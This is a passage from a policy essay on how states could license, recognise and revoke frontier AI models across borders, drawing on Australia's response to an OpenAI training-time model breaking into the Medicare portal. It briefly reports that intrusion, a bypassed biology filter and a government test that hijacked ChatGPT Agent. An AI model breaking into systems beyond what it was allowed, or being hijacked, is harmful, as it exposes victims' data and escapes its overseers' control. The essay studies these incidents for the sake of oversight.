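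Several Australian experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted by Information Age, said this would be difficult. Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company did. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation.

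### The Australian plan

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, but not the full report. One recommendation was to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes another, a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. The review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, although several were only to consider or explore a reform.

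The same day, ministers announced a new regulator and mandatory rules for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
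- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

The announced plan is not yet a licensing scheme, because it does not require companies to wait for permission. Ministers have not settled the thresholds, the reporting deadline or the penalties, and they expect to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027.

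Who the bill covers will depend especially on the meaning of "operate in Australia". OpenAI has Australian customers and an interest in a data centre, so it would probably be covered. But if a foreign start-up with no product or staff in Australia trained an agent that broke into the same portal, the start-up could remain outside the rules. The bill could instead cover any developer whose model causes an incident on an Australian computer. That would close the legal gap, but Australia would still have no easy way to make the start-up pay.

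A parliamentary committee then made 46 recommendations. The committee wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then rely on foreign assessors, much as a state does when it accepts foreign test results. To catch another incident like the Medicare one, the assessors would have to watch training itself, because the model in that case was never going to reach a pre-release test.

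The committee also wants to bar regulators from basing a penalty on information that the law made a company disclose, though they could still investigate independently. This should encourage early reports, since a company that expects a fine has a reason to delay reporting while it keeps checking its facts. But a careless company could escape punishment if its own report is the only evidence. In the Medicare case, the portal's logs might have provided independent evidence, but a smaller organisation might not keep adequate logs.

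Australia also has to consider the American response, because a fine on OpenAI could lead to a trade dispute. The Trump administration has already objected to Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, and Washington called another online safety plan "censorship", according to TimesLIVE.

### What an American licence would have given Australia

If the United States had required a licence in June 2026, the licence's value to Australia would have depended on which activity it covered and whether the two governments had an agreement.

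| | Licence to release models | Licence to develop models | Development licence plus an agreement with Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers the June model** | No, because OpenAI did not plan to release it | Yes | Yes |
| **Could ban live internet access during training** | No | Yes, as a condition | Yes, as a condition |
| **Who must hear about the intrusion** | Nobody | American regulator | Both governments |
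| **Who can inspect the training records** | Nobody | American regulator | American regulator, and Australia if the agreement says so |
| **Who can stop the training** | Nobody | American regulator | American regulator, possibly at Australia's request |

A development licence might have prevented the intrusion, which none of Australia's own tools could have done. But the American regulator could have treated the intrusion as a minor breach, since the victim was abroad and the stolen statistics were mostly harmless. California's existing reporting law, for example, mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report this one even to California.

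An Australian licence alone would not have solved the problem either. If it covered only ChatGPT, Australia could hardly revoke it because of an experimental model that no Australian could use. If it covered OpenAI as a company, the regulator could ask whether a developer that took 54 days to notice a break-in was fit to hold it. But revoking the licence might cut off millions of Australians from ChatGPT over an incident that did little damage, so it would make more sense to add a condition requiring better monitoring.

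### When the home state cuts off foreign users

A home state has much more power over its developers, because their managers, bank accounts and weights are usually within its reach. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to switch off two models for everyone within hours. An Australian licence for those models, or Australian recognition of an American licence, would not have kept them available. A licence permits a company to supply a model but does not usually oblige it to, and no Australian court could have ordered the American government to allow the export.

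The letter covered only Anthropic's models, and other companies' models remained available, so the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry overstates the effect when it says this left Australia "without access to frontier AI capability". But the academy is right that the next interruption could last longer. A host state could ask for advance notice and time for hospitals and other essential users to switch to another model, though its home-state partner would probably reserve the right to act at once in an emergency.

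The parliamentary committee recommends supporting Australians who adapt models with public weights. A foreign government cannot switch off a copy that runs on an Australian server. That independence also makes these models the hardest case for a host state that wants to enforce its own licence.

### Weights published in an unlicensed state

Suppose a developer in state D, which requires no licence, publishes the weights of a model that state B considers too dangerous. People in B download it the same day. B can order local websites and cloud companies to remove the model and can prohibit businesses from using it. A hospital or bank would probably obey, but someone planning an attack would not.

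The hardware is too common for B to find every user. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes

or 500 gigabytes. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, with some room for the calculations. This is a single server, whereas Trager and colleagues would license data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Smaller versions of the model would need even less.

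B can place duties on the first company in its territory that builds a product with the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that brings the model to Europe counts as its provider. Such duties help with ordinary products, whose makers have a business to protect, but not with private misuse.

No remedy can get the weights back. If D had promised to give notice of dangerous releases, B could use the time to repair vulnerable software or warn laboratories that make DNA to order. But a state that requires no licence may not know about a release in advance. Neither the American review nor China's draft export rules would stop such a release.

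### A move to the laxest recognised state

If B accepts licences from both A and C, a developer can choose the easier regulator, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. Suppose A takes eight months to decide and C takes two. A model that earns $100 million a month and becomes obsolete on a fixed date would earn an extra $600 million if its developer applied in C. The developer could use that money to relocate many engineers, or leave them in A and set up a small company in C to hold the licence.

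Bank regulators had a similar problem with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which they closed in July 1991 after discovering a huge fraud. The group's holding company was in Luxembourg, but the group did much of its business elsewhere, and no single regulator supervised all of it. In 1995 the EU required a bank to have its head office in the state that licensed it.

B could similarly refuse to recognise C's licence unless the people who control training and approve releases work in C. It should also require the developer to disclose whether another state has already refused the model. If the developer has recently moved to C, B could insist on inspecting C's review and suspend recognition until satisfied. The agreement must include these inspection rights and the safeguard clause from the start, because C will have little reason to grant them once it has attracted the developer.

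The developer's original home state may also block the move. If that state controls exports of model weights, the developer needs permission to take the model abroad. However, staff can leave and use their knowledge to train another model.

### A revoked licence and a model that still runs

Suppose A revokes Heron's licence after someone finds a way past its biology filter. A can order the developer to close its service everywhere, including on servers it rents abroad. A has much less power over a copy that a customer in B bought and runs itself. B may also have no legal ground to stop that customer if B issued its own licence.

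The best remedy is for A and B to agree that when A suspends or revokes a licence for safety reasons, the model is automatically suspended in B for a short time. B's regulator could then have ten days to decide whether to continue the suspension under its own law. A would have to notify B within hours and explain the danger, and B's law would have to let its regulator give orders to cloud companies and private operators.

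Automatic suspension should not cover every revocation. A might revoke a licence because of an unpaid fee or a political dispute with the developer, and hospitals in B should not lose a useful model for either reason. A time limit on the suspension also gives B a chance to reject a revocation made on a pretext.

B must also be able to find the copies. A hash, a short code calculated from the file, can identify an exact copy of the weights, but changing a single weight changes the hash. The licence should therefore require the developer to record who receives each copy and to include a shutdown duty in its contracts. If a copy is in a country outside the agreement, A and B can only ask that country for help.

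### Evidence that the home state keeps secret

A home state may tell its partners that a model passed testing but refuse to say which tests it ran. The United States could do this with its classified hacking tests. By mid-October, no one had publicly answered Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary testing agreements with the American and British institutes. In one test, American officials found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, these weaknesses let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI's own checks had not found this, which is a good reason for a foreign government to want access for its testers too. But such access is voluntary, and the Trump administration temporarily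 asked developers not to give Britain new models before release.

An Australian parliamentary committee suggested requiring developers who train frontier models in Australia to give early access to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This condition would not apply to a model trained in the United States. American intelligence agencies might share their findings with the directorate, since the two countries are close intelligence partners, but a regulator would struggle to cite those findings publicly as grounds for refusing a licence.

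An agreement could let a few of B's officials with security clearance inspect the evidence in A without taking copies home. If A refuses, B can require the developer to submit the model for B's own tests before selling it in B. A can block this too by forbidding the developer to share the model. B then cannot obtain the evidence and can only refuse to recognise the licence. Its people will have to do without the model or use it at a risk that B cannot assess.
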